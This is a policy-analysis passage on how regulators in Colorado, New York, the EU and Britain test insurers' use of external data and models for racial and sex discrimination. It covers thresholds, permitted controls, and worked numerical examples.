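The second tolerance, the 0.80 limit, is also redundant, because any insurer that passes the dollar test automatically meets it. The gap and the $18.51 limit are both proportional to the same $370, so the dollar test amounts to a 5% limit on the price ratio. The 0.80 figure comes from US employment law, where regulators use it to compare groups' selection rates. Applied to premiums, it would let an insurer charge one group nearly 25% more than another at equal risk.

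Neither number is well justified. Huang and Hooker took both from existing practice and would like future tolerances to be based on what the extra premiums cost consumers. Even a small gap of $18 a year adds up to $1.8 million across 100,000 drivers. But an accurate insurer can fail a strict limit if the risk measure is noisy. In the earlier example where half the variation in recorded cost was noise, an insurer that charged exactly the true cost appeared to have a gap of $25, or 5.9% of the average premium if the groups are the same size.

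### Colorado's law and its unfinished test

Colorado has come closest to a numerical rule. Its *Senate Bill 21-169*, which became law in July 2021, bans unfair discrimination in insurance by race, sex, disability and several other characteristics. The law focuses particularly on external consumer data, such as credit scores, education, occupation, home ownership and purchasing habits.

Using such data counts as unfair discrimination if the data correlate with a protected characteristic and their use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for the group. The outcome must also exceed "the reasonable correlation to the underlying insurance practice", including losses and underwriting costs. This resembles conditional parity with losses as the risk measure, but the law doesn't list the controls or set a number for what is reasonable. It leaves the testing rules to the insurance commissioner,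 who must give insurers a reasonable time to fix a problem. Insurers' submissions are confidential, although the commissioner may publish aggregated data.

The commissioner's staff released a test for life insurance in September 2023, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*. Insurers that use external data would have had to run it every year:

1. Infer each applicant's race or ethnicity from name and address with BIFSG.
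2. Regress approval decisions, and separately the premium per $1,000 of cover, on race. The regression may control for policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use, and nothing else.
3. Stop if no racial difference has a p-value below 0.05.
4. Stop if the difference is less than 5 percentage points for approvals or 5% for premiums.
5. Otherwise, run the coefficient-shift test from the previous section on each external variable, and fix the model if any coefficient changes.

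The draft sets no minimum size for the change in the last step. The American Academy of Actuaries pointed out that adding variables to a regression often changes the other coefficients anyway, so almost any external variable could fail. An insurer that broke the rule could have faced fines, an order to stop the practice, or the loss of its licence.

The premium threshold is ambiguous. One sentence compares a group's premium with the average for all policies, while the next refers to the difference between groups. Suppose white customers pay $1.47 per $1,000 of cover and Black customers, who hold a third of the policies, pay $1.56, so the average is $1.50. Black customers pay 4% more than the average, but the gap between the groups is 6% of the average, so the insurer could pass on one reading and fail on the other.

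The draft also appears to add each year's data to the old data instead of replacing it. If an insurer sold the same number of policies each year, had an 8% gap for three years and closed it completely in the fourth, it would still show a gap of about 6%. Combining the years would give small insurers larger samples but hide recent changes in either direction.

In October 2025, Colorado extended oversight duties from life insurers to car and health insurers without adopting a test (Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues, 2025, *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation*). Insurers must have procedures for detecting racial discrimination and must remedy any they find through quantitative testing.

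Colorado still has no standards for that testing. In its *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* (2025), the Colorado Division of Insurance excused life insurers from describing their tests in their 2024 and 2025 reports, but expected descriptions in later reports. The Division reissued the bulletin on June 10, 2026. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the waiver now covers life, car and health insurers until the state adopts testing rules. The 5% limit that Huang and Hooker applied to car insurance comes from a draft life insurance rule that never took effect.

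### The life insurers' alternative

In June 2024 the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), a trade association, proposed a replacement for Colorado's draft. According to Xin and colleagues in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, the proposal would give insurers more freedom to choose the outcomes, the control variables and the method of inferring race, and the regression would also control for the output of the insurer's own model. They mention no numerical threshold.

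If the test controls for the output of the insurer's own pricing model, or any other risk measure taken from that model, a price that follows the model exactly passes by construction. The test could still detect an underwriter who overrides the model in favour of one group, but not a model that infers group membership from credit data.

In July, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) raised the related concern that the model's output could already reflect the control variables, in which case the regression would include them twice. The academy otherwise welcomed the flexibility, though it doubted that Colorado had enough life insurance applications for a statistically significant result. In a second letter in September, the American Academy of Actuaries (2024) agreed with other participants that premiums are generally a poor outcome to test in life insurance, because they depend on many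 factors outside the models.

### New York, the European Union and Britain

New York's Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 (July 2024), which covers underwriting and pricing with external data or AI, leaves most of these choices to the insurer. Insurers should assess whether the results have a disproportionate adverse effect on "similarly situated" customers or on a protected class. Only the first comparison necessarily controls for risk. Insurers don't have to collect data on group membership and may infer it with accepted statistical methods.

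The letter requires no particular method and sets no threshold. A January 2024 draft listed several measures, including ratios of outcomes between groups and standardised differences in averages. Huang and Hooker note that an insurer could calculate each one with or without controls for risk, and that the draft did not specify which. Under the final letter, an insurer that finds a disproportionate effect has to look for a legitimate explanation and change its practice if there is none. Even if there is one, the insurer should search for a less discriminatory alternative.

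EU and British law set no statistical threshold either. Under the EU's directives on race and sex and Britain's Equality Act 2010, a neutral practice is indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the company cannot show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Once a claimant shows enough to suggest discrimination, the burden of proof moves to the company, which may have to pay compensation if it loses.

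The EU has a stricter rule for sex. A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice has barred insurers since December 2012 from charging men and women different prices for the same cover. The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling still let insurers use variables that correlate with sex, such as a car's engine size, if they are risk factors in their own right. An auditor could check this by testing whether engine size predicts claims among drivers of the same sex, but the guidelines don't prescribe a test.

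Britain's Financial Conduct Authority also expects insurers to monitor whether some groups of customers get worse outcomes than others, again without a numerical limit.

| Rule | What it tests | Permitted controls | Threshold | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2021 law | Negative outcomes beyond what losses and costs justify | Not listed | None | Time to remedy the problem |
| Colorado's 2023 draft, not adopted | Equal average outcomes after controls | Policy type, amount of cover, age, gender, tobacco use | p < 0.05, and 5 percentage points or 5% | Test each external variable and fix the model |
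| ACLI's 2024 proposal | Differences that the model's output does not explain | Flexible, plus the model's output | None reported | Find the variables responsible and remedy the problem |
| New York's 2024 letter | Disproportionate adverse effects | Insurer's choice | None | Justify or change the practice, and look for alternatives |
| EU and British equality law | Unjustified disadvantage to a group | Decided case by case | None | Possible compensation |

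### The dispute over controls

Insurers and consumer advocates disagree most about which differences between customers a price may reflect. Actuaries worry that a short list of controls will make legitimate prices look discriminatory. The American Academy of Actuaries asked why Colorado's draft left out health history, which life insurers have long used. Suppose a medical condition doubles the premium, and 10% of group 1 has it compared with 4% of group 0. Group 1 then pays 5.8% more than group 0 on average, so without a control for health history, the insurer would fail a 5% limit on the gap between groups even if the condition fully justifies the higher price.

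Life insurers also objected to detailed rules in general. In *Colorado rule bars AI, data discrimination in life insurance*, Morelli quotes ACLI's Brian Bayerle calling Colorado's approach "extremely prescriptive". Bayerle was talking about an earlier draft on how insurers should govern their use of data, but insurers made the same complaint about the testing draft.

Consumer advocates doubt that some of the variables measure risk. Consumer Reports' *Memorandum of Support for SB 21-169* (2021) objected to pricing based on credit history, education and occupation, which it called "highly questionable socioeconomic data". Andrea Kuwik of the Bell Policy Center, a Colorado research group, told legislators that external data can be an inadequate indicator of risk. Both were supporting the bill, not discussing how to design a test, but if they are right, an auditor should not control for these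 variables.

In the Federal Trade Commission's figures for car insurance, credit scores raised the average predicted cost of Black customers by 8.9%, even without their proxy effect. If premiums followed those predictions, this difference alone would exceed a 5% limit in an audit that did not control for credit scores, but would count as legitimate in one that did.

The scores also generally predicted claims within each racial group, so they carry information about risk, but that does not mean insurers should be free to base prices on them. Colorado's draft would have settled that question in advance by listing the permitted controls. New York leaves the choice to insurers, who have an obvious incentive to choose controls that shrink the gap.
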